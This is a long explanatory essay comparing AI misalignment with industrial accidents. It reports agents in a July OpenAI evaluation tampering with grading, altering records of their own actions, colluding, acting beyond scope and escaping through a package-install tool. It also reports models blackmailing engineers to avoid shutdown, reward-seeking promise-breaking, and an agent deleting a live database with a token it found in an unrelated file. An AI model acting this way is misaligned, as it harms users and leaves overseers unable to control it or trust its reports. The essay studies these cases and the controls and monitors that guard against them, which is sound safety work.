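Persistence can explain how long the agents kept going, but not why they turned from the task to the scorer. An agent that was only persistent would have kept attacking its assigned program. These agents tried to replace their target programs with easier ones, tamper with the grading and alter the records of their own actions. They seem to have been pursuing a passing score, which is what training had rewarded.

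The agents' notes also show that many recognised the limits they were crossing. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, but none did. A few agents did refuse to take part.

Neither reading explains very well how the agents treated one another. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the rest. Another stopped because its task did not permit harm to real systems, but when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as permission. OpenAI suspects the habit of collaborating spread from training exercises in which agents were supposed to work together.

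By August OpenAI had gone beyond its first description and listed four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It still called the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the company wrongly thinks its problem is "mostly prosaic".

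The evidence best fits a combination of the two readings: training had taught the model to seek a passing score, and impossible tasks and large budgets gave it reason and time to go to extremes. That is misalignment, but there is little sign of any larger aim. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same investigation, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. Smaller budgets and an easy way to stop would be enough for a system that is merely too persistent, but one that has learned to chase scores also needs different scoring. OpenAI is now building graders that reward a model for reporting that a task is broken.

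### Why different goals can call for the same means

Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) connected the break-in to an old warning that powerful AI would go wrong by seeking capabilities. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the reasoning in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They argued that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate aims, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. For example, someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to row across the Atlantic will both start by trying to raise money. Bostrom lists five such aims: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

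The argument needs four premises:

1. The system is an agent that compares possible actions by how far they would advance its goal and carries out the best.
2. Its goal concerns the future and is open-ended enough for more time and resources to help.
3. It can work out that resources would help and that an interruption would hinder it.
4. Nothing else that it takes into account, such as a prohibition, outweighs the advantage.

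Such a system therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid interruption whatever its goal is, even if it has no survival instinct or hostility to people. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible chess. It could pursue that goal by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputes how widely the second premise holds. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of Google's translation system, whose only goal is to translate the sentence it is given. More intelligence would improve the translation without making the system care about the future. Drexler also draws on another of Bostrom's theses, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, to argue that a highly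 intelligent system can have a small, short-lived goal. Such a system would waste effort by gathering resources, and developers can train wasteful behaviour out of it.

Current agents seem to lack stable long-range goals. Each July agent existed for a single run at a single task. Several accepted experiments that were almost certain to ruin their own attempt, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive for self-preservation. Yet the agents did seek resources. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The tools classified 66 as showing a broad interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, though the researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely.

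The behaviour of the July agents therefore weakens Drexler's objection but does not refute it. Retrieving a flag is the kind of bounded task he has in mind, and the resources the agents gathered were useless in the end. But training had strengthened their habit of looking for unauthorised access, which it should have removed. The work could also continue after the agents that began it had finished, because each agent could leave notes for the next. When the agent that founded the message board was nearing the end of its run, it passed its findings to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed much of the cheating.

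### Tools, agents and services

All of this assumes that people will build agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research group that warned about AI catastrophe, Holden Karnofsky (2012) asked why they should. Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that Omohundro's argument took agents for granted, and he contrasted them with tools. Both calculate which action would score highest by some measure, but a tool displays the result, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it ranks routes and leaves the driving to the user, who can ignore it. Karnofsky expected even very advanced AI to work like this by default, since nearly all software did. A self-driving car is roughly a route planner that also drives the route.

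Some people told Karnofsky that competitors would build agents anyway in a race for power. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to apply the research group's safety theories. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern points to a more ordinary pressure to build agents. People who ask for directions want to arrive, so a system that takes them there is worth more than one that gives advice. Waiting for human approval also slows decisions. If approval takes a share h of the time needed for each decision, even infinitely fast software can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. At a trading firm where people account for half the delay, faster software can at most double the speed, a limit that rivals can avoid by removing human approval.

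Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to examine and which experiments to run learns more than one that waits for its inputs. An agent can always act as a tool by only reporting, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool. As Gwern notes, this holds only if the agent can learn when action is unhelpful, and the July agents had not learned this.

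Karnofsky later changed his mind about part of this after getting to know the field. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he used to think experts might have a good reason for being unconcerned about AI risk, and that the distinction between tools and agents was a strong candidate.

Drexler's position lies between Karnofsky's and Gwern's. He accepts that companies will build agents but regards them as one product among many. He describes AI as a set of services, each with a limited task, time and budget, which can be combined to produce even very broad abilities. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* makes the main later criticism, that he neglected foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many jobs. Where Drexler would have built a system that could only translate, developers now often use a model that can also write software, so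 they have to limit it through its instructions and permissions.

Gwern's economic prediction has proved correct. OpenAI sells a coding agent called Codex and trains its models to work for long periods and to delegate to one another. One of Karnofsky's safeguards has held up less well. He suggested that a tool could safely collect information if its developers gave it a few simple, approved actions. Installing packages was such an action, and the July agents used it to get out.

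A more modest version of Drexler's central idea survives. Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm it, so the agent becomes a tool again at risky moments. OpenAI tested the reviewer on transcripts from July and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging for Drexler's view that developers can keep a capable system within bounds, although misconduct is easier to catch in transcripts that investigators have already studied.

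Bounds set only by written instructions are weaker. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute tested models from two companies on simulated networks. The prompt told the agents which networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but the agents also had live internet access. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 cases of agents going beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 17 involved the other company's models. Uber's software would not engage on a road that the company had not mapped, whereas these agents could keep working after going beyond the limits in their prompt.

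## Measuring whether failures are random or consistent

Many of the July agents pursued the same unwanted aim, but a single incident cannot show how AI systems usually fail. If their failures are mostly random and vary between attempts, the comparison with accidents works even for agents. A system that goes wrong in the same direction every time has something more like a wrong goal. To find out which is more common, researchers can give a model the same task many times and compare the results.

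*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) presents the best evidence for the accident comparison. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It found that models' errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned and acted. The researchers conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

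The phrase "hot mess" comes from an earlier blog post by one of the researchers. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) objected that the usual warnings about superintelligent AI assume it will be "supercoherent", meaning that everything it does serves one goal. Humans are apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet they undermine their own plans and change their minds about what they want.

### Bias and variance

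Suppose one bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, while another is right on average but varies by a kilogram or two between readings. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance. Averaging ten readings removes most of the second scale's error but none of the first's.

Together, bias and variance make up the total error:

error = bias² + variance

Error here means the average squared distance between a system's results and the correct result. Bias is the distance from the average result to the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average. Hägele and colleagues divide the variance by the total error to get error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from inconsistency between runs. It is 0 if a system makes the same errors every time, and 1 if its results are right on average and all the error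 is variance.

Suppose two AI systems each attempt the same ten tasks many times. System A fails each task on 20% of its attempts. System B always passes eight of the tasks and always fails the other two. For the formula, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the correct result is always 1. System A averages 0.8 on each task, which is 0.2 below the correct result, so its squared bias is 0.04. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16.

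| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Squared bias over ten tasks | 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Variance over ten tasks | 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 | 0 |
| Total error | 2 | 2 |
| Error-incoherence | 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8 | 0 ÷ 2 = 0 |

System A's owner can deal with most of its failures by running it again. If the runs are independent, the chance of two failures in a row is 4% and of three is 0.8%, so a few reruns are usually enough if she can tell when a run has failed. If she can't tell, taking the majority result of three independent runs still raises the success rate from 80% to about 90%. Rerunning System B doesn't help because it will fail the same two tasks again, as will every other copy of it (a common-cause failure), so someone has to find out what is wrong with it.

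Hägele and colleagues liken failures of System A's kind to industrial accidents and failures of System B's kind to misalignment.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. All of these are 2025 models, well behind the ones in the July incident. They worked on three main kinds of task:

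- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a science test, and MMLU, a general-knowledge test
- software repairs from SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes real problems in published programs and a set of small automatic tests checks its work
- questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question, with a new random seed each time. For the software repairs, they applied the squared-error formula to the results of the automatic tests. Multiple-choice answers have no natural distance between them, since B is no closer to C than to D, so they compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Like squared error, it splits into a bias part and a variance part.

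Their clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions a model reasoned about for longer, which held for every leading model they tested. It also rose with the number of actions in the software repairs. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every run.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could have produced this pattern. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Both halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were considerably less consistent, so difficulty alone cannot explain the pattern. Long reasoning may still not be the cause, because some questions have only one answer that is easy to justify briefly but several that a long argument can make plausible. The extra inconsistency would then come from the question,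 and we would learn little about the model from it.

By contrast, a larger reasoning budget, which allows a model to think for longer, made most of the models slightly more consistent, with the exception of Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that the larger budget helps a model go back and correct its mistakes.

Averaging worked more predictably. The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from the theory, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and did not change the bias. But they point out that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, where nobody can reset everything between attempts.

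Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate than smaller ones on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their errors were more consistent on the easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although this last trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The models apparently learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

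### What a high score means

It is tempting to read a high error-incoherence as a sign that a system is erratic. For a single pass-or-fail task, however, it means only that the system usually succeeds. If the success rate is s, the bias is 1 − s and the variance is s(1 − s), so:

error = (1 − s)² + s(1 − s) = 1 − s

error-incoherence = s(1 − s) ÷ (1 − s) = s

When an agent's success rate on a task improves from 20% to 90%, its error-incoherence therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.9, only because it fails less often. An agent that fails every time has an error-incoherence of 0, even if it fails in a very different way on each run. The measure is more informative when researchers pool many tasks, because it then separates a system like A, whose failures are spread thinly across tasks, from one like B, whose failures fall on the same few tasks.

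Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rises on questions that take more reasoning. This arithmetic does not explain that result, because accuracy falls on those questions, which would push error-incoherence down on a pass-or-fail measure. The arithmetic is more likely to affect claims about model size, because a large model that solves a hard problem half the time will look less coherent than a small one that never solves it.

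The blogger RobertM made a related complaint in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost perfectly incoherent, but it could still pursue goals of its own. A broken program that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought that the results on size leaned the other way, since the larger Gemma 3 models were more consistent on four of the five groups of questions. He added that a small model that fails consistently because it lacks the ability is not misaligned.

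The Tempe car supports that last point. The other Volvos in Uber's fleet ran the same flawed software, so they would probably have failed in much the same way in the same situation. Under the formula, such consistent failures count as bias, even though hitting a pedestrian served no goal. Ordinary machines often fail consistently because of a design flaw, which is why manufacturers recall whole models. Consistent failure is therefore evidence of misalignment only when investigators can rule out a defect or a lack of ability.

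Two of the researchers replied in the comments on RobertM's post. One agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The study measured only whether errors agree across separate runs, not how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within one long run are connected. *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence", but the abstract in its conference listing still uses "incoherence".

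The other researcher apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper, writing that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but put no real effort into how the remaining error divides between bias and variance. The researcher argued that people are better off if a model's bad behaviour varies between copies and over time than if it is consistent, and maintained that two of the paper's three comparisons show a clear link between intelligence and incoherence.

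Those two comparisons are the bowl exercise and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence. Neither measured the errors of a working language model, so RobertM's argument about size is stronger. He did not dispute the link with length.

### Different routes to one result

A system with a single aim can also look inconsistent. A bare list of what the office agent tried, from the shared password to the letter to the travel company, would show no obvious pattern. In a discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's original post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter similarly argued that an agent may look less coherent because it is more goal-directed and reacts less automatically.

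This has little effect on the exam and software results, which depend on the final answer or the repaired program. It matters more for the open-ended questions about AI risk, where the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. They had no correct answer to measure bias against. Ten different arguments for staying switched on could therefore count as high variance, even though all ten support the same conclusion.

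Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and another between that objective and what the developers intended. They chose tasks in which they believed the scoring matched the intention. They worry that where developers have specified the objective badly, the second gap would come to dominate, because the other errors shrink as models improve. This is the limit on their findings that matters most for the July incident. It applies to the July agents because OpenAI's training had rewarded passing scores, including some that agents obtained by cheating.

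### Blackmail in fictional dilemmas

Other researchers have looked directly for consistent tendencies. In 2025 Anthropic published its *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, which placed models from across the industry in fictional ethical dilemmas. Some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic found the same general problem when it assessed its own Claude 4 models during training.

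The models misbehaved only some of the time, which shows a problem with treating inconsistent failures as accidents. If a model blackmails the engineer in 30 out of 100 runs, and the correct result is no blackmail, its success rate is 70% and its error-incoherence is 0.7. By that measure, most of its error is random, even though the blackmail in all 30 runs was aimed at keeping the model switched on.

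One objection is that the dilemmas were contrived. A model trained on many thrillers may continue the plot as a thriller would, and a model that detects a test may behave as the testers seem to expect. The experiments are good evidence that a model can blackmail someone when the situation encourages it, but they don't reliably indicate how often it would do so in ordinary work.

### Testing whom the model tries to please

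*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that depends less on a convincing story. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for misaligned behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data shows that the grader rewards even numbers, and the model replies with 4.

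Reward-seeking is usually invisible, because a model trying to please the grader behaves just like one trying to help the user as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. The researchers therefore had to make the grader's preference conflict with the user's. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it or suspect a test. GPT-5.5 suspected a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred.

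Instead the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained it further on invented articles, papers and textbooks written as though some fact were true. One of their facts concerned two ways of writing the same operation in the programming language Python, the list comprehension and the for-loop. The experiment ran as follows:

1. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another authority, such as the user, prefers loops.
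2. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.
4. They subtracted the second copy's rate from the first copy's rate to get the "grader gap".

If the copies use comprehensions 70% and 30% of the time, the grader gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means that the model more often follows the other authority's preference. Reading hundreds of pages about comprehensions might make a model use more of them regardless of who likes them. Using two copies guards against this explanation because both have read about both styles.

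To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to flatter the user, another to flatter the grader and a third to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured authority each time. They also tried it on a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

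They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

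In a further experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The researchers ran each combination about 300 times.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
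|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Error-incoherence can also mislead. In these figures, if keeping the promise counts as success, the late version scores 0.13 under one belief and 0.91 under the other. Its failures would look consistent in the first case and occasional and accidental in the second, although only its beliefs about rewards had changed. Anyone who pooled the two sets of runs would see a model that breaks its promise about half the time, apparently at random.

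The results come from intermediate versions of one model, and safety training might have changed their behaviour. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. Both sets of documents reduced the early version's promise-breaking to well below its original rate, perhaps because they drew so much attention to honesty. The difference between the copies is therefore more reliable than either rate alone.

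In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations but not others. For example, a model might reason about graders during agentic work that resembles its training but not in ordinary conversation. This is much less than a lasting plan, but it is still a consistent tendency that an ordinary test score would not reveal.

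### How a tendency spreads in training

A tendency of this kind can grow even if no grader rewards it directly. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 30% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. In 100 attempts, the model would succeed 18 times when it thinks about the grader and 28 times when it doesn't. If training reproduced only the successful attempts, the model would think about the grader in 18 out of 46 attempts, or 39%. After many rounds, it could do so in almost all of them.

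Biologists use the Price equation to calculate this sort of change in a population under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. The first experiments used a simple system that only assigned probabilities to a fixed set of actions. They kept the reward rule constant and varied how strongly a trait correlated with good actions. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and rarer when they correlated negatively. Later experiments tested how accurately the equation tracks traits in small language models.

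Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It describes mathematically the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. They report verifying it in several training set-ups, and they hope that measuring these pressures will help developers remove the cause of a misaligned trait. The framework can explain how a consistent tendency arises, but experiments like the one with the promise are still needed to determine whether a particular model has one.

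The variety of training tasks may matter too. A trick for one video game doesn't help in another, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in both. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study the competition between task-specific tricks and reward-seeking reasoning. When the training tasks were varied enough, reward-seeking reasoning came to dominate, even if it was very rare at the start. Real training is far more complicated, but the toy model suggests a reason why companies that train on more and more kinds of task might get more consistent misbehaviour.

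Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a position between the two camps. It describes current misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like an effort to do well in training and evaluations. These observations are compatible, just as a student can make careless mistakes throughout an exam and still copy from a neighbour whenever the invigilator looks away.

### Evidence that would decide the matter for long tasks

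Exam questions and short repairs are a weak guide to how an agent fails when it works for days. A better experiment would give an agent the same long task many times, in separate copies of the same environment, and classify each failure by both its outcome and the steps that led to it. The results would help distinguish between explanations for the failures.

| What researchers could do | Result that would favour random failure | Result that would favour a consistent aim |
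|---|---|---|
| Compare how the failed runs end | The endings have little in common | Many runs reach the same unwanted result by different routes |
| Change what the agent believes the grader rewards | The failures stay much the same | The failures shift towards whatever the agent believes will score well |
| Leave a flaw in the scoring that an agent could exploit | Few runs exploit it, and only by chance | Many runs look for it and use it |
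| Repeat the test with versions from later in training | The failures remain scattered | The failures become more alike |
| Make the task longer | Both the steps and the endings vary more | The steps vary more, but the endings still agree |

The July evaluation, in which about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, does not count as 700 independent runs, because the agents were reading one another's messages and adopting one another's goals. They agreed partly because they influenced one another. The second message board, which agents created after OpenAI had wiped the first, is better evidence of consistency.

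## Checking where the system can act and how it can be stopped

Whether a system fails at random or in the same way every time, the damage depends on what it can reach before somebody stops it. A robot vacuum cleaner can repeat a mistake every day and only scratch the skirting board, while a program with access to a hospital's records can do serious harm with one random error. Engineers already have terms for how far a car's software can act without a driver, and many of them are useful for agents too.

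### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the standard vocabulary for driving automation. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels by how much of the driving the software does and who takes over when something goes wrong.

| Level | Who steers and controls the speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over after a failure | Where it works |
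|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No stated limits |
| 1 | Software does one of the two, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Within its operational design domain |
| 2 | Software | Driver | Driver | Within its operational design domain |
| 3 | Software | Software | A person who must be ready when the software asks | Within its operational design domain |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software | Within its operational design domain |
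| 5 | Software | Software | Software | Any road and conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage |

An operational design domain can set limits on place, road type, speed, time of day and weather. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Another is a lorry that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day along set roads. Features at Levels 3 and 4 monitor these limits while driving and will not engage outside them.

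A high level of automation does not imply a large operating domain. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because physical barriers keep everything else off their course. A Level 3 feature that has to cope with mixed traffic and bad weather on an open road is much harder to engineer. Similarly, an AI agent with less autonomy can have more access. An agent that asks before every step but holds the passwords to a company's bank accounts could do more harm than one that works without any approval on a computer with no network connection.

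SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" for cars, partly because autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. A Level 4 car has a lot of autonomy in the looser sense of choosing actions without a person's approval, but only over how to drive.

### What limits the harm a car can do

A car is in one place at a time. At 45 mph, Uber's top speed for its test cars, it covers three-quarters of a mile in a minute, so it endangers only the people in it or near that stretch of road. Its software also has few controls. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) lists the driving tasks as steering, accelerating, decelerating and signalling. Another car with the same software can repeat the mistake, but somebody has to build that car and put it on the road. A serious crash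 tends to stop the car that caused it, and people notice at once.

Most of these limits don't apply to an agent with an internet connection and credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that a computer accepts as proof of permission. It can act on any connected machine that accepts its requests, as when OpenAI's research agent got into the Medicare portal on another continent. If its developers gave it no tool for a job, it can write a program to do it. Running many copies of the agent takes computing time but no factory. Its actions may also leave no visible damage to prompt an investigation.

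An agent gets all these powers from what people connect it to, and people can withhold them. An agent that can only read one spreadsheet and reply in text can affect less than a car can. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent that controls almost every consumer device and could destroy data on a catastrophic scale if it misbehaved. They consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident itself, and it is one reason they favour decentralisation.

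### The objection that roads are open too

A public road is also an open environment. A sofa may fall off a lorry, or a police officer may wave traffic through a red light, and no engineer can list every such event in advance. Uber had not planned for a pedestrian who crossed where Herzberg did. If openness makes agents hard to control, self-driving cars ought to have the same problem.

Cars and agents can both face situations that were missing from their tests. But a car's software can respond only by steering, changing speed or signalling, whatever the situation. Engineers can therefore work out where the car could go in the next two seconds (about 130 feet of road at 45 mph) and check whether anyone is there. They can also choose one response, slowing to a stop, that is acceptable in most situations nobody foresaw.

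An agent's set of possible actions can grow while it works. When it finds a password, it can do whatever the password allows, and when it writes a program, it gains an ability it lacked at the start. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI's July evaluation because he thought it had relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. He thought someone should reconsider which tools the system may use, and whether the task should continue, each time the system gains a capability. A car doesn't need this kind of review during a trip because its controls stay the same.

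The difference is still one of degree. Manufacturers can update a whole fleet over the internet, so a faulty update could affect thousands of cars in one night. An agent with five fixed tools and no way to run its own code has a limited set of controls, much like a car's steering wheel and pedals. Its developer still has to consider what each tool makes possible, since the July agents got out through a tool for installing software packages.

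### The PocketOS deletion

An owner can also misjudge how much access an agent has. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms and similar businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. Mahmoud Abdelwahab later gave the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

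The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a practice copy of the system where mistakes should do no harm. When it hit mismatched credentials, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave full access to his Railway account. The agent sent a single deletion request. Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

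The volume held live data, and deleting it also deleted its backups. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

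Railway eventually recovered everything, as Tom's Hardware also reported. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps disaster backups at a separate site, and the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that each gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. By either account, Crane had left a token in the file without knowing how much access it gave.

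The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession, but the model generated it afterward in answer to his question, and it may not describe what led to the action, so the record of permissions is better evidence. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* noted that Crane himself blamed the surrounding systems more than the model.

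An employee with that token could have caused the same loss with one careless command, so in this respect the case resembles an ordinary industrial accident. But most employees doing a routine job in the staging environment would not have searched unrelated files for a key to get past an obstacle. The agent did this in pursuit of its goal, then caused the loss through what looks like a plain mistake about the volume.

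Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, are "advisory, not enforcing". He wanted tokens limited to particular operations, backups kept away from the original data, and a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. Railway has since given users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Its website had already allowed this for deletions made by hand, but the interface for programs, which the agent used, had not.

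### Car safety devices and their AI equivalents

A seat belt limits injuries without preventing the crash, and two controls on agents limit damage in a similar way. Least privilege restricts what an agent can reach, much as a valet key starts a car but does not open the glovebox. Reversible actions let people undo a mistake. Abdelwahab describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

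Both controls carry over well, and an undo button can do better than a seat belt because it can remove the harm completely. But it works only inside a system that keeps the old version. It can't recall an email that a customer has read or make a stranger forget a trade secret. Both controls also have to cover every route, just as a car needs seat belts in the back as well as the front. Railway's 48-hour delay didn't help PocketOS in April because it didn't cover the route involved.

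When a manufacturer finds a dangerous fault, it recalls every car of that model and replaces the part. This can take months, and some owners never respond. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it much faster, by cutting off all its users at once. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI halted access to a model during a limited internal trial after it kept looking for ways around restrictions. The company then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before putting the model back into restricted use.

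Withdrawing a model is harder once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it up, because the developer cannot delete their copies. To fix an unwanted tendency, developers have to retrain the model rather than replace a part. Retraining may change other behaviour, so they also need to repeat their tests.

A recall can begin only after somebody learns of the fault. The first global rules for fully driverless systems, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles' performance after release and report the results. Every vehicle must also carry equipment that records safety data for later inspection, and manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, according to UN News. These duties would also suit companies that run AI agents, since OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover the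 Medicare break-in.

A safe stop is harder to transfer from cars to AI. SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state, usually at the side of the road, that a vehicle should reach when it cannot finish its trip. If a Level 4 car reaches the end of the motorway while the person in the driver's seat is asleep, the software pulls over. If a faulty brake drags the car to the left, the software corrects the steering and brings the car to a safe place.

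A fail-safe is the software equivalent of pulling onto the hard shoulder, but an agent often has no safe point at which to stop. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one, and someone stops it after it has deleted half the old records but before it has checked the copies. Stopping there may be worse than letting it finish. Database transactions partly solve this by making a group of changes take effect together or not at all. But they can't undo emails the agent has already sent, or stop other programs it started that keep running without it.

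An agent needs brakes that work automatically, because a person may not be able to apply them in time. Nine seconds would not have been enough for Crane to notice the deletion and intervene. Financial markets already have automatic brakes, called circuit breakers, which halt trading. Regulators introduced new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes and automated trading probably played a part. Limits on prices are easy to set because prices are numbers. An agent's owner can likewise limit how many files it may delete or how much money it may spend.

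Much misconduct has no such number, so OpenAI built a monitor that reads all of an agent's work and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. Because it relies on judgement and can misjudge, it is more like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal than a circuit breaker.

In July, the agents reached other companies' computers, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out. OpenAI could therefore have stopped them by shutting down its own machines, but nobody there knew that it needed to. If an agent had copied its weights elsewhere, shutting down OpenAI's machines would not have stopped that copy.

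### The case that ordinary controls are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a combination of such methods can keep AI under control. They think the debate focuses too much on the extremes of training the model so well that people can leave safety decisions to it and having a person approve every action. Like Gwern, they expect a system that needs approval for every action to lose to less careful competitors, unless the person approves actions without really checking them.

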